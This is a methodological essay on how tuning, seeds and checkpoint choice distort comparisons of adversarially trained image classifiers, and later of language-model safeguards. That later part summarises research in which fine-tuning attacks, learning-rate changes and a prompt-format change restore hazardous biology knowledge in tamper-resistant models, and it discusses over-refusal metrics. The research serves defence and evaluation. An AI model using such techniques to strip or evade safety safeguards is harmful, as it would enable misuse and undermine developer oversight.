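*RobustBench* seems the natural place to compare such methods. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each network themselves instead of accepting the entrant's figures. They also flag results that AutoAttack may have overestimated, and list the lower accuracy if another attack finds one. To keep the test reliable, they exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly (including the smoothed classifiers discussed in an earlier section) and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input.

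The leaderboard lists each entry's architecture and marks the use of extra data, so readers can look for comparable networks, but it does not list how much tuning each entry received. In Croce and colleagues' printed snapshot, the first and third places on CIFAR-10 came from the same paper, with robust accuracies of 66.56% and 64.58%. The higher entry used extra images, and the lower one used synthetic images and a deeper network. Two entries from one paper can therefore differ by about two points because of choices the leaderboard leaves open, and that difference is as large as the gain claimed for many new methods.

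### Twenty-one methods with one recipe

Pan and Yao removed most of these differences. They reimplemented every method in one code base, banned extra data and used one architecture for each dataset, ResNet-18 in the case of CIFAR-10. All methods trained for 100 epochs with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them, and repeated everything with three seeds. These are 11 of their 21 CIFAR-10 results:

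| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack, mean ± spread (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 82.36 | 55.05 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 55.33 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 56.69 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 56.43 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 53.99 | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.64 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
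| PGD-AT | 85.35 | 48.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 49.15 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 52.40 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 2,121 |
| FGSM-AT (plain FGSM) | 69.17 | 42.99 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 50.74 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 |

The best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD-AT with weight averaging and take roughly 40% as long. N-FGSM takes 28% as long and scores 2.7 points lower. These are good trade-offs for someone with little computing power, and they are probably the benchmark's most useful result.

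Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, which avoids collapse by removing label information during training, so it deserves a closer look. They also worked on three other methods in the benchmark, all variants of one idea. LIET is the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet it also leads PGD-AT with weight averaging, by 19.88% to 19.77%, a difference of about one standard error. Nothing suggests that Pan and Yao favoured LIET, but they know better than anyone which settings suit it, and using the same settings for every method does not remove that advantage.

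### Best of three when some runs collapse

If Pan and Yao had reported only the best of three runs, FGSM-RS would have looked much better. By the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, the expected best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For FGSM-RS that is 4.5 points, which would raise its score from 43.1% to 47.6%, level with N-FGSM.

But this estimate is probably too high, because the scores don't look normally distributed. Two runs at 46.2% and one at 36.9% would give exactly the published mean and spread, and the low score would be close to plain FGSM's 37.3%. The same pattern fits the PGD-10 results. One of the three runs probably collapsed early, so its selected checkpoint came from the first part of training.

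Suppose that each run works with probability 1 − c and scores G, or collapses with probability c and scores B. The mean is G − c(G − B). The best of n runs falls short of G only if all of them collapse, so its expected value is G − cⁿ(G − B). The inflation is therefore

$$(c-c^{\,n})\,(G-B).$$

With c = 1/3, three runs and the scores above, this comes to 2.7 points for FGSM-RS. For ELLE, using the runs near 47% and 3% inferred in the first section, it comes to 13. The table compares the expected best score under the two models:

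| | FGSM-RS, best of 3 (%) | FGSM-RS, best of 10 (%) | ELLE, best of 3 (%) | ELLE, best of 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 47.6 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| Runs either work or collapse | 45.8 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 47.0 |

The formula for normally distributed scores predicts that ten runs of ELLE would produce a network with 71% robust accuracy, which is absurd. Scores far below the mean don't imply that others lie equally far above it. Once one run has worked, repeating the training improves the best score very little.

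Publishing only the best run also hides how often a method fails, and even three seeds are too few to estimate that rate well. One collapse in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 91%. A method that collapses one time in five has a 51% chance of showing no collapse in three runs, so the small spreads of the benchmark's top methods don't prove that they are stable.

### Choosing a checkpoint with one attack and reporting another

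Choosing checkpoints on held-out images improves on much of the earlier work, where researchers often used the test images. But the choice still depends on PGD-10, while the final score comes from AutoAttack. PGD-10 can miss a loss of robustness that AutoAttack detects, as it did in Pang and colleagues' experiments. More validation images would not help, because the error comes from the choice of attack rather than from chance.

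For 19 of the 21 methods, AutoAttack accuracy is between 4.0 and 7.1 points lower than PGD-10 accuracy. The exceptions are SSAT, which drops 14.1 points and falls from 14th place to 19th, and ELLE, which drops 18.3 points. Running PGD for more steps would not have revealed SSAT's weakness, since its accuracy under 50-step PGD is still 51.46%. PGD-AT with weight averaging rises from seventh place under PGD-10 to first under AutoAttack.

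It is not clear how much of SSAT's loss comes from the selection rule, because we don't know whether an earlier checkpoint was more robust under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on a few saved checkpoints, using the validation images, would settle this. Pan and Yao also report SSAT's score under CR Attack, which they helped to develop. It is 38.32%, almost exactly the AutoAttack score. Selecting with CR Attack would have been safer for SSAT, though it misses part of ELLE's weakness.

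PGD-10 is good enough to detect a complete collapse. Plain FGSM has an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28% in the benchmark, with a spread of only 0.30 points, so it looks weak but dependable. In *SORA*, the same method on the same architecture scores 0.00%. Most likely, Pan and Yao's rule kept a checkpoint from before the collapse, which would also fit FGSM's low clean accuracy in the benchmark. A practitioner who monitors PGD accuracy can also keep an earlier checkpoint, but training to the end produces a network with no robustness.

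### Plain PGD-AT with the shared settings

The plain PGD-AT result of 44.33% under AutoAttack is surprisingly low, 4.2 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues obtained with ResNet-18. Both teams use a weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1, and select checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy. Pan and Yao also use strong label smoothing, but the same amount made ResNet-18 slightly more robust in Pang and colleagues' test.

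The learning-rate schedule is a more plausible cause. Pan and Yao raise and lower the rate in one smooth cycle, whereas Pang and colleagues cut it in steps. Rice and colleagues had shown that the schedule alone can lower PGD-AT's result by five points, and the two ResNet-18 results differ by 5.2 points under PGD-10.

Weight averaging raises the result to 50.49%. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, yet they list PGD-AT with and without it. Memory use peaked at 1.30 GB for plain PGD-AT, and at 1.39 or 1.40 GB for PGD-AT with averaging and the simplest single-step methods. The difference is about the size of two extra copies of the network's weights, so plain PGD-AT was probably the only method trained without averaging.

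This matters for the benchmark's main conclusion, that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 faster methods beat plain PGD-AT under AutoAttack (one of them by 0.01 points), but none beats PGD-AT with weight averaging. Pan and Yao use the stronger, weight-averaged version for most of their detailed comparisons, and readers should ignore the weaker baseline.

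They also argue that weight averaging and label smoothing "do not introduce any comparative advantage" because every method gets them. But the same setting can help some methods more than others, as Pang and colleagues' weight-decay results showed. Averaging added 6.2 points to PGD-AT here but only 1.4 in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, so its benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe and could easily depend on the method too.

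The shared recipe also doesn't cover settings specific to each method, such as the weight on ELLE's penalty, and Pan and Yao don't explain how they chose those values. If they took the values from the original papers, some methods were trained with values suited to a different schedule.

### The same methods with a second recipe

*SORA* trained many of the same methods on ResNet-18, mostly with the settings their inventors recommend. Its learning rate peaks at 0.2 instead of 0.1. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, each over three seeds:

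| Method | Pan and Yao (%) | *SORA* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 18.60 ± 19.21 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 42.49 ± 0.05 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 43.96 ± 0.31 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 14.15 ± 20.01 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 40.33 ± 0.13 |

NuAT is the best single-step method with the benchmark's recipe but close to useless with the one in *SORA*. ELLE fails in the benchmark but behaves well in *SORA*. Each paper treats all its methods consistently, but someone who read only one would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one method, because whether a method collapses depends on the recipe as well as the method.

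On CIFAR-100, NuAT averaged only 14.41% in the benchmark, with a spread of 3.29 points. *SORA* reports that NuAT's training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so it lowers the weight on NuAT's penalty from 4 to 1. With that change, NuAT averaged 22.19% on the same architecture, with a spread of 0.08 points. The recipes differ in other ways too, so the weight may not explain the whole gain.

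(One set of baseline results in *SORA* needs caution. AAER, an extension of N-FGSM, appears with 33.03% clean accuracy and 43.96% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, which is impossible.)

### Fixed settings for SORA and a search for its rivals

SORA fixes the new method's settings because, the researchers argue, a method that needs a new search for each dataset is no longer fast. It allows searches for the baselines, which the researchers started from published settings.

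The strongest evidence for SORA comes from PATHMNIST, a set of small microscope images of nine kinds of tissue. SORA reaches 35.54% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%. However, that comparison uses N-FGSM's default step. In an appendix, halving the step raises N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08% and its clean accuracy from 74.86% to 85.16%. SORA averages 43.56% under PGD-10, so its lead shrinks from 24.7 points to 6.5. (The appendix gives no AutoAttack score for the tuned version, and PGD-10 badly overstated the robustness of the default one.)

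Keeping the default is reasonable because the halved step lowers N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%, so no value in the search works well on both datasets. But the researchers had also used PATHMNIST to choose two of SORA's three settings, because on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 SORA almost always took the maximum step and those two settings hardly affected the results. On PATHMNIST, with the maximum step the researchers adopted, PGD-10 accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 45.56% across nine combinations of the two settings. They kept the highest-scoring combination, which averaged 43.56% over three seeds.

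So SORA's fixed values were chosen with PATHMNIST in view, and N-FGSM's were not. A fairer test would let every method have one configuration, chosen for both datasets together. The published searches contain enough results for a rough version, using PGD-10 accuracy on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18:

| Method and setting | CIFAR-10 (%) | PATHMNIST (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
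| SORA | 48.64 | 43.56 | 46.1 |
| ELLE, penalty weight 4,000 | 44.27 | 43.08 | 43.7 |
| ELLE, default weight 1,000 | 45.10 | 40.52 | 42.8 |
| N-FGSM, half step | 39.84 | 37.08 | 38.5 |
| N-FGSM, default step | 48.73 | 18.84 | 33.8 |

SORA still comes first, but its lead over N-FGSM falls from 12.3 points to 7.6. ELLE is only 2.4 points behind SORA, although it takes about twice as long to train and uses three times as much memory. The paper's central claim that one configuration of SORA works across very different datasets holds up in this test.

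Datasets that were not used to choose the settings provide even better evidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM with its default settings is slightly more robust than SORA under AutoAttack on three of four architectures, with a lead of 2.3 points on one of them. N-FGSM is also ahead on TISSUEMNIST, another medical dataset, by 0.3 to 1.8 points on the ResNet-18, WideResNet and SENet architectures. SORA has higher clean accuracy in all of these cases, so the two methods mostly differ in how they trade clean accuracy against robustness. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA leads by 3.0 points in robust accuracy and 7.9 in clean accuracy, but each figure comes from one run.

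### When each policy is fair

Shared settings are useful for a team that already has a training recipe and wants to replace PGD with something faster, because they can show which methods work without further adjustment. The benchmark also takes little compute. Going by Pan and Yao's training times, one run of all 21 methods on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 GPU hours, and three seeds take 52. Shared settings also limit researchers' freedom to help one method more than another, which matters when they invented some of the methods. But NuAT and ELLE show that the results may hold for only one recipe. Repeating the benchmark with a second learning-rate schedule would check this with little extra compute.

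Researchers have to tune both methods before claiming that one is more robust in general. A method may score low with shared settings only because the learning rate was wrong for it. For example, researchers who worked on FreeAT recommend a maximum learning rate of 0.04, but the benchmark uses 0.1 for every method. Trying 20 configurations of each of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10 would take about 350 GPU hours, or two weeks on one GPU, not counting attacks on the finished networks. That is a lot for a student but not for most research groups. Tuning would be much harder on Tiny-ImageNet, where one run of PGD-AT takes eight hours.

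Comparisons of fast methods should also include the time spent searching for settings. Three training runs of LIET take longer than one run of PGD-AT with weight averaging, and so do four runs of N-FGSM. Someone who has to tune a fast method for a new dataset may therefore do better with a slower one that works the first time. On PATHMNIST, training with two PGD steps gave 40.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.3 points more than SORA, but used three gradient computations per update where SORA used two.

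When a paper advertises a method's speed and reports its accuracy after a search on the same dataset, the training time should include that search. Trying ten configurations of N-FGSM at 1,941 seconds each takes 19,410 seconds, nearly three times as long as a single run of PGD-AT with weight averaging. The search adds less time per run if many later training runs reuse its result. PGD-AT also needs tuning, since plain PGD-AT on ResNet-18 has scored from 44.3% to 48.5% depending on the recipe.

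## Language-model safeguards whose results depend on the evaluators' settings

Safeguards are defences that developers add to language models to stop them from helping with harmful requests, such as questions about making weapons. As with image defences, small differences in settings can change published results a lot. Most of the evidence concerns the settings evaluators choose for their tests, and few researchers have measured how much results depend on the safeguard's own settings.

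### What developers tune and what it costs

A filter is the simplest safeguard to tune. It scores how likely each request or reply is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Safety training has more settings. RepNoise, a method by Rosati and colleagues, trains a model to minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{forget}}+\beta\,L_{\text{noise}} .$$

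The first term keeps the model good at ordinary text, the second makes it worse at producing harmful answers, and the third pushes its internal signals for harmful requests towards random noise. The weights α and β set the strength of the safety training, much as β does in TRADES.

Methods also differ in which parts of the network they alter. RepNoise acts on every layer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with several others, including CAT and DeepRefusal. CAT trains the model against small changes to the numbers that encode its input. DeepRefusal switches off the model's refusal signal in randomly chosen layers and trains the model to refuse anyway.

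A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, like an image classifier that always gives the same answer. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is therefore the equivalent of lost clean accuracy in image models. A common test is XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a Gemma model with a safeguard called Self-Defend fully refused more than half of these prompts. Other safeguards caused much more over-refusal on some models than on others, so a refusal rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

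### Two published safeguards tested again

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further. A little fine-tuning can remove ordinary safety training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, as PGD-AT trains a network against altered images. The version that Qi and colleagues tested is meant to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 71% without TAR.

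Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of their fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times on the released model with the released code, changing only the random seed. The reported figures fell within the range of the five runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

The original RepNoise code always presented the attack's training examples in the same order, so repeated runs gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise.

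When evaluators run an attack on a safeguard several times, they should report the most successful run, because an attacker can also repeat the attack and keep the best result. If an attack works in half of its runs, a test with one seed has a 50% chance of missing it, and a test with five seeds has about a 3% chance. Reporting the best of several training runs of a defence, however, overstates how well the defence works.

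Qi and colleagues also found that attacks generally worked more consistently when they replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used library. Changing only the learning-rate schedule made one erratic attack on TAR succeed reliably. They found that 75% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they used separate data, they still found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

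Averaging results over many attacks can also hide a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues' main results average over 28 attacks. Only two of these used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, and their paper reports that LoRA largely broke TAR. Suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 70%. The average is 28%, close to guessing, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

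### A second version of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues released a new version of the TAR model in October 2024, after removing biology text they had found in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the new version for most of their tests, including the five-seed runs above.

The first version had another weakness, which appeared without any fine-tuning. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy was 24.0% with the standard prompt, but 39.8% when Qi and colleagues added a marker for the beginning of the text. It exceeded 45% when they put the question in the model's usual chat format and took the answer from its full reply. The new version fixed this, at a price:

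| | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, standard prompt (%) | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| WMDP-Bio, with beginning marker (%) | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Garbling of answers to harmless biology questions (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
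| Compliance with other harmful requests, HEx-PHI (%) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The second version hides the dangerous knowledge better but often answers questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Both versions also comply with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model does. The side effects also depend on the prompt. On a set of reasoning problems, the second version scored 24.9% without the beginning marker and 0.2% with it, while the original model's score changed by about one point.

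All these results come from one released RepNoise model and two TAR models. They are strong evidence against the claims made for those models, but weaker evidence about RepNoise and TAR as methods. Qi and colleagues did not retrain either safeguard with a new seed or different weights on its loss terms, and they say that further changes might make both more durable.

### Small test sets and unstated settings

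*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests are often too noisy to compare safeguards. Common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 examples. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Beyer and colleagues also ran one automated attack on a Llama model in several reasonable ways. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across five set-ups that differed in prompt format, numerical precision and the filtering of invalid text. Chance may account for part of that range, because each test used only 100 prompts. Five set-ups with the same true success rate, tested on separate samples of that size, would typically span about 10 points. These tests all used the same prompts, so chance probably explains less than that, but it can't explain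 the drop to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer recommends.

Small samples also affect measurements of over-refusal. A 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 was safer and less prone to over-refusal than earlier models. From a graph, Beyer and colleagues estimate that o1 correctly handled 232 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 222 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculate a p-value of 0.12 and call the difference inconclusive.

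But their test ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. As with two networks tested on the same images, the result depends on how often they failed together. The p-value would be about 0.14 if they never did, and about 0.002 if Claude also failed on all 18 prompts that o1 got wrong. (Beyer and colleagues accept the paper's overall conclusion because it also rests on larger internal tests.)

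### Judges that make mistakes

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't. For a language model, someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model, called a judge. Let s be the true share of harmful replies, m the share of harmful replies that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

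$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f .$$

Suppose two models with different safeguards each give harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge misses a tenth of these. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of one model's harmless replies and 12% of the other's, the measured rates of harmful replies are 10.8% and 19.8%. Safeguards can change how a model writes, so a gap like this can appear between two equally safe models.

The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended on who judged the responses. With an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks in one set and Claude resisted 78.9%. Human raters put the figures at 92% and 90%. This reduced o1's lead from 8.6 points to 2, a difference that is not significant by Beyer and colleagues' test.

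They also compared two popular judges on 5.27 million replies. The gap between the judges' verdicts varied by up to about 25 points, depending on the attack and the model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on two of its settings, the prompt and the underlying model.

Judge error matters more when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if any reply is flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. This is another case of selection inflation, except that here extra attempts make the safeguard look worse.

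In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters checked 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by swapping two percentages.) On a smaller set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These figures show that, under these attacks, a judge's flag is weak evidence that a reply is harmful. They are not general error rates, because the sample left out every reply that the first judge had passed, including most plain refusals.

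### Comparing safeguards at the same refusal rate

As with clean accuracy for image models, researchers can adjust two safeguards until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many harmful ones they stop. Suppose a filter's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread, with a mean of 2 for filter A and 2.5 for filter B. B separates the two groups better, but its developers chose a higher threshold:

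| | A: harmless blocked (%) | A: harmful blocked (%) | B: harmless blocked (%) | B: harmful blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' thresholds (A: 1, B: 2) | 15.9 | 84.1 | 2.3 | 69.1 |
| Thresholds matched at 5% over-refusal | 5.0 | 63.9 | 5.0 | 80.4 |

At the developers' thresholds, A blocks 15 points more of the harmful requests. At matched refusal rates, B blocks 16 points more.

Published filters differ at least this much in how readily they block. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives these averages for four of them, each used in its standard way:

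| Filter | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 |

WildGuard beats Aegis on both measures, so that comparison needs no matching. It is unclear whether WildGuard separates harmful from harmless requests better than ShieldGemma, because ShieldGemma might catch far more harmful requests at a lower threshold.

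Filters matched on one dataset may not be matched on another. ShieldGemma rarely flags harmless items in *Safety-Flag*, but *TRACE* (2026) found that ShieldGemma models flagged harmless items much more often than they missed harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares filters both at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with a score averaged over all thresholds. The average is fairer to a filter with a badly placed threshold, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

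Evaluators can match filters without retraining them if they have enough harmless prompts. XSTest is rather small for this, since a measured rate of 5% on its 250 harmless prompts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Matching safety-trained models takes more work because someone has to train each one at several strengths.

Methods that act while the model runs are easier to adjust. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested refusal steering at three strengths and two other such methods at four, then plotted how protection varied with over-refusal. The main results use a chosen strength for refusal steering, which raised over-refusal on XSTest by about 10 points, and default strengths for the other two. The plot allows a rough comparison at similar over-refusal rates, but the main results do not match those rates across methods.

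*TERM* (2026) plots its own safeguard against seven others. On all three main models, its safeguard has the best protection and the lowest over-refusal, so readers can rank the plotted points without matching the safeguards on either measure. But each safeguard appears at only one setting per model, and a rival might do better at another setting.

### No agreed epsilon and no AutoAttack

Image researchers can agree to test at an epsilon of 8/255, but language-model researchers have no comparable limit on what an attacker may do and no standard set of attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the tests in the papers on four safeguards and found no evaluation common to all four. They also cite a review which found that papers often claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best safeguards lasted only several hundred.

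*TamperBench* applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models and gives each attack 40 tuning trials per model. It counts only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%, since a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous even if it never refuses. Under the most harmful attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published safeguards.

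The 10% limit is less exact than an epsilon. The knowledge test has 560 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit allows a drop of 4 points. Some attacks that do more damage than allowed will probably pass by luck. The search also selects for high scores from an automated judge, so it may favour attacks that the judge scores too highly. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such high scores on all 21 models.

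Hossain and colleagues gave the attacks on every model the same tuning budget, but they didn't equalise the tuning of the safeguards. For the five protected models, they used weights released by the original researchers, who had each chosen their own settings. There is little direct evidence about safeguard tuning. None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons described here gives several safeguards equal tuning budgets and then compares them at the same refusal rate. *CTBENCH* came close to an equivalent comparison for certified training.

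One likely reason is that training and attacking a language model takes far more computation than most CIFAR-10 experiments, so few groups can repeat the training with several seeds, let alone search a grid of settings. Another is missing code. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* leaves out the safeguard ReFAT because it has no official implementation and the researchers could not reliably reproduce its published results. Hossain and colleagues could include ReFAT because they attacked an already trained model, which tests that model but not whether others can get the same protection by training with ReFAT.

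## Practices that make comparisons more trustworthy

Most of the faults described so far have known remedies. Each remedy deals with only one or two faults, so a sound comparison needs several. Some remedies take days of computing, while others only require researchers to record what they did.

### Tuning the baseline and publishing the search

Retuning the baseline usually corrects the largest error. After Mao and colleagues retuned IBP, it beat the original score of every newer method on one MNIST test. Retuning also takes the most work of any remedy, because researchers have to get someone else's method working before they can train it many times. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined a set of published defences and spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

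A retuned baseline can still be badly tuned, as SABR was when its search range left out the best box sizes. Including the baseline's published configuration among the trials takes little extra compute and helps guard against this. The retuned version should then do no worse than the published settings, apart from noise.

When researchers publish the search ranges, the number of trials and the result of every run, including failed ones, readers can see whether some methods were tuned more than others. This takes little extra work if the training code logs each run automatically. Readers can also use the log to work out which method would have performed best with fewer trials. But the log doesn't include anything the researchers learned before they started it.

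That gap may be large. Varoquaux, in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, reports that almost half of the authors who tuned their models did so by hand. They typically tuned three to five settings and trained fewer than 50 models. Most also tuned their baselines, but that could mean two trials or forty. (Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied, and careful tuners may have been more willing to answer.)

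### Separating the choice from the final score

When researchers choose a configuration on held-out images, they avoid inflating the final score by picking one that happened to do well on the test images. This leaves fewer images for training, and the choice is unreliable if too few are held out. Pan and Yao used 1,000 validation images to choose checkpoints. Suppose researchers choose among 20 configurations with a real spread of 1 point and a seed spread of 0.2 points, and that any two networks disagree on 10% of images. By the earlier formulas, the configuration that scores best on 1,000 images should have a true advantage of about 1.5 points over the average configuration. With 5,000 images, the expected advantage rises to 1.75 points.

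The winning settings' score on the validation images is still inflated, by about 0.8 points with 1,000 images and 0.25 points with 5,000. Retraining with those settings on new seeds and reporting the mean score on the test images removes this inflation. The mean has to exclude the run that won the search, because it won partly by luck. Retraining doesn't correct for a search that was more thorough for some defences than for others.

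Using the test set only once prevents researchers from letting its results influence their choices, for example by changing the method after a disappointing score. The only drawback is that they lose the chance to fix a mistake. But this protection is incomplete for CIFAR-10, because its test images have been public for years and every new defence builds on ideas that were kept because they scored well on those images.

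### Whether rankings survive a reused test set

There is good evidence that this reuse does less harm than one might expect. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the original source, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of 34 ordinary classifiers fell by between 3 and 15 points on the new images.

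The most accurate classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new images. If the classifiers had adapted to the old test images, the newest ones should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images are slightly harder. They also took a classifier whose settings had been tuned on the old test set and searched again over the learning rate, weight decay and one other setting. The best result on the new images was 85.8%, compared with 85.3% for the old settings. Some of that gain may be chance, because 85.8% was the highest of many noisy scores.

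Their test would miss a loss that affected every classifier equally, as they acknowledge, because it would inflate absolute scores but leave the order unchanged. Moritz Hardt argues more broadly, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while absolute scores don't.

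A new defence often leads by only a few tenths of a point, however, and a ranking can be stable overall while close neighbours change places. The accuracies that Recht and colleagues publish make it possible to check this. The table covers all 561 pairs of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, using accuracies rounded to a tenth of a point:

| Gap on the old test set (points) | Pairs | Pairs that changed order on the new set |
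|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 44 | 17 (39%) |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 69 | 8 (12%) |
| 0.9 or more | 448 | 0 |

For gaps of up to 0.3 points, the old order predicts the new one not much better than chance. Random variation could explain this even if the field hasn't overfitted to the old images. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of images, the difference between their scores on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.55 points, enough to reverse many small leads. The evidence is therefore reassuring about leads of a point or more, but gives almost no support to a lead of 0.2 points.

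Recht and colleagues included one network trained with PGD-AT, and its clean accuracy on the new images fell by about as much as the other classifiers' results would predict. They did not attack the network on those images, so the result covers only clean accuracy. Researchers can also overfit to robust accuracy by repeatedly choosing defences that happen to resist the usual attack.

### A protocol for two defences

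Suppose researchers want to compare PGD-AT with weight averaging and N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, with 20 configurations for each method and five new seeds for each winner. They could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, write down the architecture, epsilon, number of epochs, search range for each method and selection rule. The rule might be the highest robust accuracy among configurations with at least 75% clean accuracy.
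2. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation.
3. For each method, train the published configuration and 19 others drawn at random from its range. Log every run.
4. Use PGD on the validation images to discard the weak configurations, then choose among the best five with AutoAttack.
5. Train each winner with five new seeds.
6. Run AutoAttack on the test images once for these ten networks, and publish the result for each image.

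At the speeds Pan and Yao measured, the training takes this many GPU hours:

| | Runs | PGD-AT with weight averaging, 7,027 s a run | N-FGSM, 1,941 s a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 | 39.0 | 10.8 |
| New seeds | 5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Total | 25 | 48.8 | 13.5 |

The two methods together take 62 hours on one GPU, or about two and a half days, plus the time for the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet the same protocol would take more than ten days.

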